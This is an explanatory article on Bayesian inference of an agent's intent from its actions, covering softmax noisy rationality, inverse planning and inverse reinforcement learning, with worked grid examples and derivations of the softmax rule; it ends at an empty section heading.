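# Bayesian inference of an agent's intent from its observed actions, assuming noisy rationality

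## What does it mean to infer intent from behaviour?

Inferring intent from behaviour means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. Suppose a woman enters an office building at noon and walks down a corridor with a café halfway along and a library at the far end. If she passes the café and keeps walking, most observers would guess that she wants the library well before she gets there. They cannot see her goal directly, though, and the few seconds of walking they have seen also fit other goals. She may be looking for a colleague, or she may want the café and have missed the sign.

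The Bayesian approach turns this guess into a calculation. An observer, which may be a person or a program, lists the goals the agent might have, assigns each a probability, and revises the probabilities as the agent acts. The observer assumes that the agent pursues its goal fairly well but makes mistakes. Engineers want such observers for robots that assist people, vehicles that must predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and security monitoring. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies a related method to payment fraud. Auditors of AI systems have a similar interest, and *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) lists detecting anomalies and misalignment among the uses of goal recognition.

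### States, goals and Bayes' rule

The *state* is everything about the situation relevant to the agent's choice, in this example where the woman stands and where the walls and doors are. An *action* is a move she can make from a state, such as a step forward or a turn. Her *trajectory* is the sequence of states she passes through and actions she takes.

A *goal* is the outcome she is trying to bring about. The simplest way to describe it is as a target state, such as "inside the library". A more general way is a *reward function*, which gives each action in each state a number, higher for what the agent wants more. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) expresses target states as reward functions for figures moving through small mazes. Each step has a negative reward until the figure reaches the goal, and the penalty for a diagonal step is √2 times that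 for a straight one. The shortest route therefore earns the highest total reward. States, actions, rewards and the rules by which actions change the state together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for the problem.

The *candidate goals* are the goals among which the observer divides its belief. Each has a *prior*, the observer's belief in it before the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal, and the *posterior* is the belief in the goal afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For a goal *g*,

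$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{P(\text{actions} \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\text{actions} \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The sum runs over all candidate goals and makes the posteriors add up to one. (Every term also depends on the layout of the building, which the formula omits for brevity.)

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants to go to the café and a 40% chance that they want to go to the library, because it is lunchtime. The observer then sees the person walk past the café. Someone who wants the library does this 95 times in 100, and someone who wants the café does it 5 times in 100, through inattention. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching probability of walking past gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the café and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the library. Dividing each product by their total, 0.41, gives about 7% for the café and 93% for the library.

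The observer's conclusion depends as much on the list of candidate goals as on the arithmetic. A goal that is not on the list gets zero probability no matter what the woman does. If she is really on her way to a lift around the corner from the library, this observer will become more and more confident of the wrong answer.

Even with a good list of possible goals, behaviour alone rarely identifies a single one. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, imagine a friend in the kitchen pouring water from a bottle into a cup. She could be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup, measuring the water or getting ready to drink, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself shows which. They class this as an inverse problem, in which many causes would produce the same observation and only further assumptions can single out a likely one. In Bayes' rule, the prior expresses the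 observer's assumptions about people and kitchens, and the likelihood expresses a theory of how an agent with a given goal behaves.

### Intent, prediction and preference

Knowing an agent's intent differs from predicting its next action. While the woman is still in the first half of the corridor, an observer can easily predict her next step, because the café and the library lie in the same direction, but can't yet tell which one she is going to. Conversely, an observer who knows that a friend is making coffee may still be unsure whether she will take the water from the tap or from a bottle.

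Inferring an agent's goal also helps predict its next action. Baker and colleagues have the observer work out what the agent would probably do under each candidate goal, then average these predictions, weighted by each goal's posterior probability. Inferring goals is useful when the surroundings change. If builders have just blocked the corridor, a program that has learned only which moves usually follow which positions has no basis for a prediction. An observer who believes the woman wants the library can look for another route there and expect her to take it.

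Intent is also narrower than preference, because a goal belongs to a particular occasion, while a preference, such as a taste for tea over coffee, lasts across situations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large example of learning preferences. The developers of Google Maps used 110 million trips to fit a model, with 360 million parameters, of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In route-finding, the destination is known and the traveller's preferences must be inferred. An observer of intent usually does the reverse, assuming the preferences (for shorter routes, say) and inferring the destination.

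Some authors use *intention* in a narrower sense. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and an intention as a commitment to executing a plan. AI researchers now largely use these words interchangeably. Here, an agent's *intent* means the goal it is currently pursuing.

### The principle of rationality

The observer has probably never seen this woman before, so they cannot estimate the likelihoods by counting how often she walks past cafés she means to visit. Instead, they can derive the likelihoods from the *principle of rationality*, the assumption that agents tend to pursue their goals efficiently, given what they believe about the world.

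The best-known version of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. One is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Another is to ignore the physics and assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock's behaviour. When neither is practical, one can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

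Baker and colleagues reverse Dennett's strategy of predicting actions from goals, so they call their approach *inverse planning*. For each candidate goal, they compute what a roughly rational agent with that goal would do and compare the result with what the agent did. Dennett also held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Inverse planning doesn't depend on that claim, only on goals organising the behaviour well enough for the likelihoods to be roughly right.

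People seem to rely on the principle from infancy. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues tested it in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Their method relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the design in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Some infants repeatedly watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, while others watched the same curved jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw a scene in which the obstacle stood off to the side, and the circle either jumped as before or went straight to the object.

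The infants who had seen the obstacle in the path looked longer at the jump, even though they already knew that movement and the straight path was new. If they had been tracking only the shape of the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. They seem instead to have expected the circle to reach the object efficiently, and jumping was wasted effort once the path was clear. The infants who had never seen an obstacle in the path looked equally long at both movements.

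Later experiments extended the result. *Teleological understanding of actions*, a review by Csibra and Gergely, reports that infants show the ability at six months or earlier, and that they show it when watching boxes, balls and robots as well as people. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to a goal infer that there is a barrier, even when the place where it would be is hidden. Infants do not treat a short route as better if it means squeezing through a narrow gap, so they do not simply expect the shortest path.

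In another experiment, an adult switched on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied the head-press if her hands had been free, but only a few did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, and the rest used their hands. Baker and colleagues interpret this as infants inferring a more complex goal when her hands were free, since someone who could have used her hands but didn't probably cares how she switches on the light as well as whether it comes on.

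This evidence shows that people expect agents to act efficiently, but it doesn't establish how efficient those agents really are. Csibra and Gergely state that the reasoning is sound only where the actor comes close to the ideal, and that an observer who doesn't know the actor's constraints may attribute the wrong goal. For example, if someone takes the long way round a building because a door is locked, an observer who doesn't know about the door will think they are going somewhere else.

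An observer that applies the principle strictly gives zero probability to any action that is not the best one for a goal. One wasted step then rules out the true goal, and no later evidence can bring it back, because Bayes' rule has multiplied its probability by zero. For example, the woman in the corridor might want the café but miss the door, stop and turn back. The strict observer rules out the café when she walks past it, then rules out the library when she turns back, since nobody gets to the library by walking away from it. The product of prior and likelihood is now zero for both goals, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined, even though any onlooker would understand what had happened.

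Allowing for error fixes this. If a person heading for the café turns back 95 times in 100 after overshooting, and a person heading for the library turns back there 5 times in 100, the overshoot and the turn back cancel exactly. Belief returns to 60% and 40%, and the next few steps towards the café will raise its share. Baker and colleagues argue against treating goal inference as deduction, because there are too many sources of uncertainty and too many goals fit any behaviour. They adopt a soft version of the principle, in which agents usually approximate the best plan and occasionally do something unexpected. Their formula, the *softmax rule*, gives every action some probability, and more to actions that serve the goal better. An agent that chooses this way is *noisily rational*.

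### Where the method came from

Researchers in artificial intelligence first studied this problem under the name *plan recognition*. An early system, BELIEVER, described by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) in *The plan recognition problem*, was a psychological theory of how people understand other people's actions. Much of the later work used logic. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) assumes that the observer has a complete list of possible plans, which in his example are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If an agent gets a gun, the observer deduces that the agent is either hunting or robbing a bank, because only those plans include getting a gun. If the agent then goes to a bank, the agent could be a hunter cashing a cheque, but Kautz's rule is to assume as few separate plans as possible, so the observer concludes that the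 agent is robbing the bank.

Most people would want to know how common bank robberies are before agreeing. Kautz accepted this, and saw it as a major strength of probabilistic methods that they can treat some plans as more likely than others before any actions are observed. His theory also assumed that the agent makes no errors. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner later removed the need for a catalogue of plans by recasting recognition as a planning problem, as *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) recounts. In their approach, a goal becomes more probable when the observed actions fit an optimal or near-optimal plan for it.

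Cognitive scientists turned to inverse planning to explain how people infer each other's intent. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier work on probabilistic plan recognition either assumed that the probability of each action given each goal was known in advance or estimated it from a large record of past behaviour. Their models compute this probability from the principle of rationality, so an observer can infer an agent's goal even in a maze that nobody has walked through before. Baker and colleagues also tested their models against human judgments, which earlier work based on rationality had not done.

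The third line, *inverse reinforcement learning*, arose because reward functions can be hard to specify. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, but for a task such as scrambling an egg it is hard to say what the reward function should be. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Stuart Russell with first formally defining the reverse task, in 1998, as finding a reward function from an agent's observed trajectories. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given way of behaving is optimal, and found a great many. They always include a reward that is the same everywhere, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good, and so cannot explain why the agent chose one action over another.

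Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir then treated the task as Bayesian inference over reward functions, assuming that the expert chooses actions by the softmax rule. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still uses their likelihood unchanged. Their approach brought inverse reinforcement learning very close to inverse planning. The main remaining difference is that the observer is uncertain over a short list of goals in inverse planning and over a whole space of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning. Economists had been estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust show that they had arrived independently at the same softmax probabilities.

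## How does the observer update its belief at each step?

The observer in the café example started with known likelihoods of 95% and 5%. Inverse planning computes such likelihoods from how well each action serves each goal. It measures this with the *action value* $Q_g(s,a)$, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts well for goal *g*. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is four steps away. A step towards the goal has a value of −4, because the agent takes that step and then three more. A step in the wrong direction has a value of −6, because the agent takes that step, another to undo it and then four to reach the goal.

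The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The sum covers all the actions available to the agent in that state and makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential keeps every probability above zero, and the values affect the probabilities only through their differences. With β at 1, an action worth 2 less than the best one is about 7.4 times less likely to be chosen, whether the goal is near or far.

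The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot infers which task a person is walking towards. The paper models the person as picking every action equally often when β is zero, and almost always picking the best one as β grows without limit. The update works with any rule that gives each action a probability under each goal, and researchers prefer the softmax for separate reasons.

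### The update and its log-odds form

The observer applies Bayes' rule afresh after each action:

$$b_t(g) = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,g)\; b_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a_t \mid s_t,g')\; b_{t-1}(g')}$$

Here $b_{t-1}(g)$ is the belief in goal *g* before step *t*, and $b_t(g)$ is the belief after it. The posterior from one step serves as the prior for the next, so the observer needs to remember only its current beliefs and the agent's current state. The final posterior is the same as if the observer had applied Bayes' rule once to the whole trajectory.

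Roboticists still use the update in this form. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that cooks alongside a person without knowing which dish the person has in mind. A cook can add an omelette's ingredients in several orders, so the paper computes each action's probability under a goal by averaging over several ways of pursuing that goal.

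To compare two goals, it is easier to add than to multiply. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs, and they follow

$$\log\frac{b_t(A)}{b_t(B)} = \log\frac{b_{t-1}(A)}{b_{t-1}(B)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,A)}{P(a_t \mid s_t,B)}$$

The last term is the *log-likelihood ratio*, the weight of evidence in a single action. It is positive if the action was more likely under A and negative if it was more likely under B. Log-odds of zero mean that the observer finds the two goals equally probable, and log-odds of 3 mean that it gives A a probability of about 95%.

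### What the update assumes

The update assumes that the agent keeps one goal throughout. If the woman in the corridor changes her mind, the steps she took towards her old goal still count as evidence for it, unless the observer's model allows goals to change.

The observer must also know the environment, including its rules. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) tested goal inference on written descriptions of a game show in which a contestant, Alice, looks for one of three trophies behind locked doors. In one version, a key opens only doors of its own colour, the bronze trophy is behind a red door and the others are behind a yellow one. If Alice picks up a red key, she probably wants the bronze. In another version, a key opens only doors of a *different* colour, and the other two trophies are behind a green door. Picking up a red key is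 now evidence against the bronze, so an observer who assumed the wrong rule would update its belief in the wrong direction.

The true goal has to be on the list, as the example of the woman heading for the lift showed. Ghose and colleagues give their robot the list of candidate goals.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive actions treats the agent's errors as independent from step to step, given the goal and the state. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this by assuming that the agent's way of choosing does not change over time or depend on what it did and saw earlier. They also assume that the agent is pursuing reward rather than, say, exploring to learn about its surroundings. The independence assumption fails when a person misremembers where the café is and makes the same mistake at every corner, because the observer counts each repetition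 as independent evidence.

### A worked example

For example, an agent starts at (0,0) on an unbounded grid with no obstacles. It can move one square north, south, east or west, with a penalty of 1 per move. Goal A is at (4,0), and goal B is at (2,3), two squares east and three north of the start. The observer gives the two goals equal priors and sets β to 1.

For an agent heading to A, the step east has a value of −4, and the other three steps each have a value of −6. Only differences in value affect the probabilities, so the observer can give the step east a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. The weights add up to 1.406, so the step east has a probability of 1/1.406 = 0.711 and each of the others has a probability of 0.135/1.406 = 0.096.

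For an agent heading to B, east and north each have a value of −5, and west and south each have a value of −7. The weights add up to 2 + 2 × 0.135 = 2.271. East and north therefore each have a probability of 1/2.271 = 0.440, and west and south each have a probability of 0.060.

When the agent steps east, the belief in A becomes 0.711/(0.711 + 0.440) = 0.62. The probabilities at (1,0) are the same as before, so a second step east raises the belief to 0.72. At (2,0) the agent is directly below B, so north is the only good move for B, with a probability of 0.711, and east is a mistake, with a probability of 0.096. A third step east therefore raises the belief in A to 0.95. If the agent goes north instead, the belief falls to 0.26.

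| Action | Probability under A | Probability under B | Added to log-odds | New log-odds | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | 0 | 0.50 |
| First step: east | 0.711 | 0.440 | +0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Second step: east | 0.711 | 0.440 | +0.48 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Third step: east | 0.711 | 0.096 | +2.00 | 2.96 | 0.95 |
| Third step: north instead | 0.096 | 0.711 | −2.00 | −1.04 | 0.26 |

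The first two steps, both east, favour A even though they lie on a shortest path to either goal. At each step, an agent going to A has only one good move, east, and usually makes it, while an agent going to B has two and would go north about as often as east. Two steps east are therefore less likely if the goal is B.

What the observer learns from an action therefore depends on what else the agent could have done. Baker and colleagues showed this with a figure walking around a wall in a maze. When the wall was solid, viewers gave goals A and B similar probabilities until the figure had passed it. When the wall had a gap that gave a shortcut to B, they gave B a lower probability while the figure was still walking around the wall, because a figure that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

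Under the softmax rule, a first step south also raises the belief in A to 0.62, even though it is a mistake for either goal. Few people would draw that inference. The belief rises because an agent heading for A has a 29% chance of making a mistake under the model, while an agent heading for B has only a 12% chance. These rates differ simply because A has three wrong moves and B has two.

The size of the effect also depends on applying the rule one step at a time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first road. A softmax over single actions gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. The paper proposes applying the exponential to whole routes instead, which gives each route a third. On the grid, B has ten shortest routes, and only one of them begins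 with two steps east. An observer who considered only shortest routes and treated them as equally likely would put A at 0.91 after those two steps instead of 0.72. In the paper's tests on taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the most likely route under the whole-route version shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, against 77.3% for the step-by-step version. That gain is small, but the two models can differ much more in how strongly a few steps support a destination.

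### Steps that reveal nothing

A step that is equally likely under both goals has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so it doesn't change the observer's belief. If B were at (6,0), directly behind A, every step east would have a probability of 0.711 under either goal until the agent reached A. The observer could watch all four steps and learn nothing about which one the agent wanted. The woman's walk up to the café door is uninformative for the same reason.

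When the observed actions fit several goals about equally well, the relative probabilities of those goals depend mainly on the prior. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver heading west in a city with five possible destinations. Three are in the east, so they soon become improbable. The two in the west share most of the remaining probability, mainly according to their prior probabilities.

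Even an agent that pursues its goal perfectly can leave the observer uncertain. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) animated a robot and a walking cube of cheese in a kitchen, and programmed the robot to help the cheese reach a coloured tile. Once the cheese stood on its tile, the robot had nothing left to do and behaved just as an indifferent robot would, so the observer model, an inverse planner, never became confident that the robot was helping. They then used a program to search for scenes that would convince the inverse planner, and found one in which the robot pushes the cheese to the tile and steps back.

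Ghose and colleagues measure how much the probabilities of the next action differ between candidate goals in each state. Their robot, the observer, tries to steer the person towards states where the difference is large. One such measure sums the differences between the action probabilities for the two goals. On the grid, it is 0.69 at the start and 1.23 at (2,0), where the routes to A and B separate. In Ghose and colleagues' kitchen, mixing batter is weak evidence of whether the person is making pancakes or muffins, since both recipes need it.

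### Predicting the next action

In symbols, the weighted average over goals that predicts the agent's next action is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_g P(a \mid s,g)\; b_t(g)$$

After two steps east, the observer assigns probability 0.72 to A and 0.28 to B. The probability that the agent goes east again is 0.72 × 0.711 + 0.28 × 0.096, or about 54%. The probability is 27% for north and just under 10% each for west and south. North is more likely than west or south because the observer has not ruled out B, although an agent that wanted A would rarely go north.

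To predict several steps ahead, the observer should work out the probability of the whole sequence under each goal and then average over the goals, because every step depends on the same unknown goal. For two more steps east, this gives about 37%. If the observer instead averaged at each step using its present beliefs and multiplied the results, it would get only 29%, because it would ignore that an agent that goes east once more is probably heading for A and so will probably go east again.

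### Noisy and missing observations

So far the observer has seen every action correctly. Suppose instead that a camera records east as north one time in ten, and north as east equally often, and that it records the third step as east. The agent may have gone either east or north, so the observer adds the probabilities of the two ways to get this recording. Under A, the sum is 0.9 × 0.711 + 0.1 × 0.096 = 0.650. Under B, it is 0.9 × 0.096 + 0.1 × 0.711 = 0.158. The belief in A rises to 0.91 instead of 0.95. The observer is now also unsure where the agent is. Because action values depend on position, it must from then on keep a probability for each combination of goal and position.

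The observer handles missing steps with the same kind of sum. Suppose it looks away for the first two steps and then finds the agent at (1,1). The agent could have gone east and then north, or north and then east. Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives 0.111 under A and 0.388 under B, so the observer's belief in A is 0.22. If the observer had seen the steps, its belief in A would have been 0.26 for the first route and 0.18 for the second. If the observer looks away for a step and never finds out where the agent went, its beliefs about the goal do not change, because the probabilities of all possible steps add up to one under either goal.

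*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) writes out this sum for an observer that receives only noisy descriptions of each state. The sum covers every sequence of states, actions and plans that could have produced those descriptions. There are too many sequences to add up exactly, so the paper approximates the sum by random sampling.

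Sometimes the observer sees only the traces of an agent's behaviour. In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger point out that people readily infer from a chewed pencil that someone was anxious, or from an open door that someone left in a hurry. They model this inference as reconstructing the events behind the traces.

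### When the agent may be mistaken

The update above also assumes that the agent knows its surroundings. If it may be wrong about them, its actions show only where it thinks its goal is. Suppose a café is at A and a library is at B, and there is a 0.1 probability that the agent has confused the two. After three steps east, the probability that it is heading for the square at A is still 0.95, but the probability that it wants the café is only 0.86. The probability that it wants the café cannot rise above 0.90, however far the agent walks. The observer will learn more when the agent arrives and either goes in or turns around.

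*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard model for such cases. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck was in neither spot.

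To reach this conclusion, the observer gives probabilities to combinations of what the agent wants and what it believes. Write *g* for how much the student likes each truck, $w_0$ and $w_1$ for his beliefs before and after he looks around, *v* for what he sees and *s* for the real situation. After an action *a*,

$$P(w_0,w_1,g,v,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid w_1,g)\; P(w_1 \mid v,w_0)\; P(v \mid s)\; P(w_0,g,s)$$

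The factor $P(a \mid w_1,g)$ is the softmax rule, with action values that depend on the student's beliefs rather than the real layout. The factor $P(w_1 \mid v,w_0)$ describes how he revises his beliefs from $w_0$ to $w_1$ after seeing $v$. The second-to-last factor gives what he can see from where he stands, which depends on the walls, and the last factor is the prior.

Walking past the Korean truck takes effort, so it makes sense only if the agent prefers another truck and thinks it may be around the corner. He turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, so he must like it less than the Korean one. Mexican food is the only remaining reason for the detour. The observer has to infer his tastes and expectations together, because it can learn little about his tastes from the detour without some idea of what he expected to find.

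Sixteen participants rated the student's tastes and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for tastes and 0.78 for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also tested a version that assumed the student knew where every truck was, which left random error as the only explanation for the walk around the building. Its correlations were 0.72 for tastes and −0.02 for beliefs. The evidence is weaker on beliefs than on tastes, because a simple rule based on the direction of movement predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model, at 0.77. That rule did worse on tastes, at 0.62, and needed ten weights fitted to the ratings.

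An observer can also use the same calculation to infer facts about the world that only the agent can see. In a second experiment, participants knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts (Afghan, then Burmese, then Colombian) but not where the carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts could be closed. The agent, who could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot and then came back to the north. Most participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, presumably closed, and the model produced the same result.

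People use such inferences to decide whom to watch and for how long. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had players look for an amulet held by one of several wizards. Players could search for themselves or pay a little to watch another player who knew where it was. On one map, they watched for 2.86 steps on average, about as long as the paper's model, which stopped when the other player turned towards one of the wizards. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7 steps. Across all maps, people tended to watch slightly longer than the model. The researchers suggest they may have done so in case the last move had been a mistake.

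Tracking beliefs makes the calculation much larger, because every candidate goal now comes with many possible beliefs, and planning under uncertainty is hard. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a shortcut. The modelled agent keeps a weighted list of ways the world might be and drops any it sees are false, as when it opens a box and finds it empty. To value an action, it estimates the effort of reaching the goal in each remaining world and takes the weighted average. This needs only ordinary route-finding, but it treats the agent as if it would have no uncertainty left after the next step. Such an agent has no reason to go out of its way just to look, as the student did when he walked around the building.

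## Why is the agent modelled with a softmax rule?

The softmax rule makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. With β at 1, the best action is 2.7 times as likely as an action worth 1 less, and about 150 times as likely as an action worth 5 less. An observer could use a simpler rule and assume, for instance, that the agent takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random. That rule also keeps one wasted step from ruling out the true goal, but it makes all mistakes equally likely. A pedestrian would be as likely to step out in front of a lorry, which may be fatal, as to wait at the kerb when the road is clear, which loses a few seconds.

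The softmax also keeps the arithmetic simple. The log-likelihood of an action is

$$\log P(a \mid s,g) = \beta\, Q_g(s,a) - \log \sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))$$

so the observer multiplies the action's value by β and subtracts a term that is the same for every action in that state. If the observer must also learn how much the agent cares about different features of a route, such as miles of motorway, the log-likelihood of whole routes under the rule has no false peaks as long as actions have certain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues show that its slope for each feature is the difference between the amount in the agent's real routes and the amount the model expects. A program can therefore find the best weights by small improvements.

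The softmax rule's convenience doesn't mean that agents follow it. Researchers have derived the rule from four sets of premises, and its randomness means something different in each. In the derivations from Luce's choice axiom and from information costs, the randomness is part of how the agent chooses. In the maximum-entropy derivation, it represents only what the observer doesn't know. In the random-utility derivation, it can be interpreted either way.

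### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed his *choice axiom* in 1959. Suppose a diner can order fish, chicken or pasta. Under the axiom, the probability that she orders fish is the probability that she orders either fish or chicken, times the probability that she would pick fish from a menu with only those two. In general, for any smaller menu *B* within a menu *A*,

$$p(a,A) = p(a,B)\; p(B,A)$$

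where $p(a,A)$ is the probability that she chooses *a* from *A*, and $p(B,A)$ is the probability that her choice from *A* is one of the options in *B*. Luce also assumed that she chooses every option at least occasionally.

The softmax form follows in a few lines. Let *B* contain only *a* and *b*, write the axiom once for each, and divide one equation by the other. The factor $p(B,A)$ cancels, so the odds of *a* against *b* are the same on the large menu as on the small one. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) gives this condition on the odds as an equivalent form of the axiom. Now take any option as a yardstick and let $v(a)$ be the odds of *a* against it. Since the probabilities must add up to one,

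$$p(a,A) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} v(b)}$$

The weights in Luce's rule are positive, so one can always write them as exponentials. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) therefore treats Luce's rule and the softmax as equivalent.

For goal inference, however, the exponent must be β times the action value, which doesn't follow from the axiom alone. It requires the further premise that adding the same amount to the value of every action leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If the weight is a smooth function *f* of the value, then $f(x+c)/f(x)$ must be the same for every *x*, and only exponential functions have that property. The premise is open to doubt because it implies that a mistake that adds two steps to the route is as likely close to the goal as far from it.

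Choice data can refute Luce's rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that a set of choice frequencies fits the rule if and only if, for every cycle of choices, the product of the frequencies is the same in both directions. Suppose a diner picks fish over chicken, chicken over pasta and pasta over fish with probabilities whose product is 0.1. Under the rule, the product for the three opposite choices must also be 0.1. The rule constrains the diner's choice probabilities but does not explain why her choices vary.

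### Random utility

Another derivation gives a reason for the softmax rule. It starts from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 suggestion that a person's valuation of each option fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever option they value most at that moment. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) describes how economists adopted this idea as the *random utility model*, in which the agent adds a random disturbance ε to the value *V* of each option and chooses the option with the largest total.

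If the disturbances follow the normal distribution, the choice probabilities have no convenient formula for more than two options. In 1976 McFadden considered the calculation impractical for more than four. The *Gumbel distribution*, which has a longer tail on the right, gives a simple answer. Under it, a disturbance is below *y* with probability $\exp(-e^{-y})$. If option *a* has disturbance ε, it therefore beats option *b* with probability $\exp(-e^{-(\varepsilon + V_a - V_b)})$. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals, averaging over ε and substituting $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ gives

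$$P(a) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-t \sum_b e^{V_b - V_a}\Big)\, dt = \frac{e^{V_a}}{\sum_b e^{V_b}}$$

Suppose an agent adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, its choices follow the softmax rule with β = 1, and larger disturbances give a smaller β. McFadden reports that, among disturbances that are independent and identically distributed across options, only the Gumbel gives this rule.

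The same formula describes either one person whose tastes fluctuate or a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each observed once. Neither case requires anyone to make a mistake. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) interprets the disturbances as parts of the reward that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. For example, a woman walking to the library might step towards the café because a friend has waved to her. Her step is sensible, and it looks random only because the observer doesn't know about the friend.

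The derivation still assumes that the disturbances affecting her are independent across options and new at every step. A friend who keeps waving breaks this assumption, and so does a lasting mistake about the café's location.

### Maximum entropy

*Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. According to the principle of maximum entropy, someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should choose the most even one that fits those facts, because any other would add assumptions that the facts don't support.

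In the simplest case, the observer knows only the agent's average reward. It maximises $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, subject to that average and to the probabilities adding up to one. Introducing a multiplier for each condition, β for the average and λ for the total, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\log p(a) - 1 + \beta R(a) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(a) \propto \exp(\beta R(a))$$

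Here β is chosen so that the agent's average loss matches the one the observer knows. Suppose the agent is at (0,0) on the grid, heading for A. East is the only good step, and each of the other three is worse by 2. If the observer knows only that the agent loses 0.58 per choice on average by not always stepping east, then the agent must err 29% of the time, because each mistake loses 2. The observer has no reason to think one mistake is more likely than another, so it assigns each a third of that 29%. These are the softmax probabilities for β = 1.

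Ziebart and colleagues apply the principle to whole routes, matching the average of each route feature instead of a single average reward. They fitted their model to taxi trips described by 22 features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. Because the fitted model matches the drivers' average on every feature, a program that follows it will get as much reward on average as the drivers did, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. This guarantee is more useful for imitation than for inferring intent, since many different rewards can fit the same averages.

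This justification does not require the agent to choose at random. A driver could follow a fixed plan every day, and the softmax would still summarise what the observer knows from the averages alone. However, an observer inferring intent would need to know the average reward under each candidate goal before knowing which goal the agent had. In practice, the observer assumes a value of β instead, and choosing that value is a problem in itself.

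### The cost of thinking

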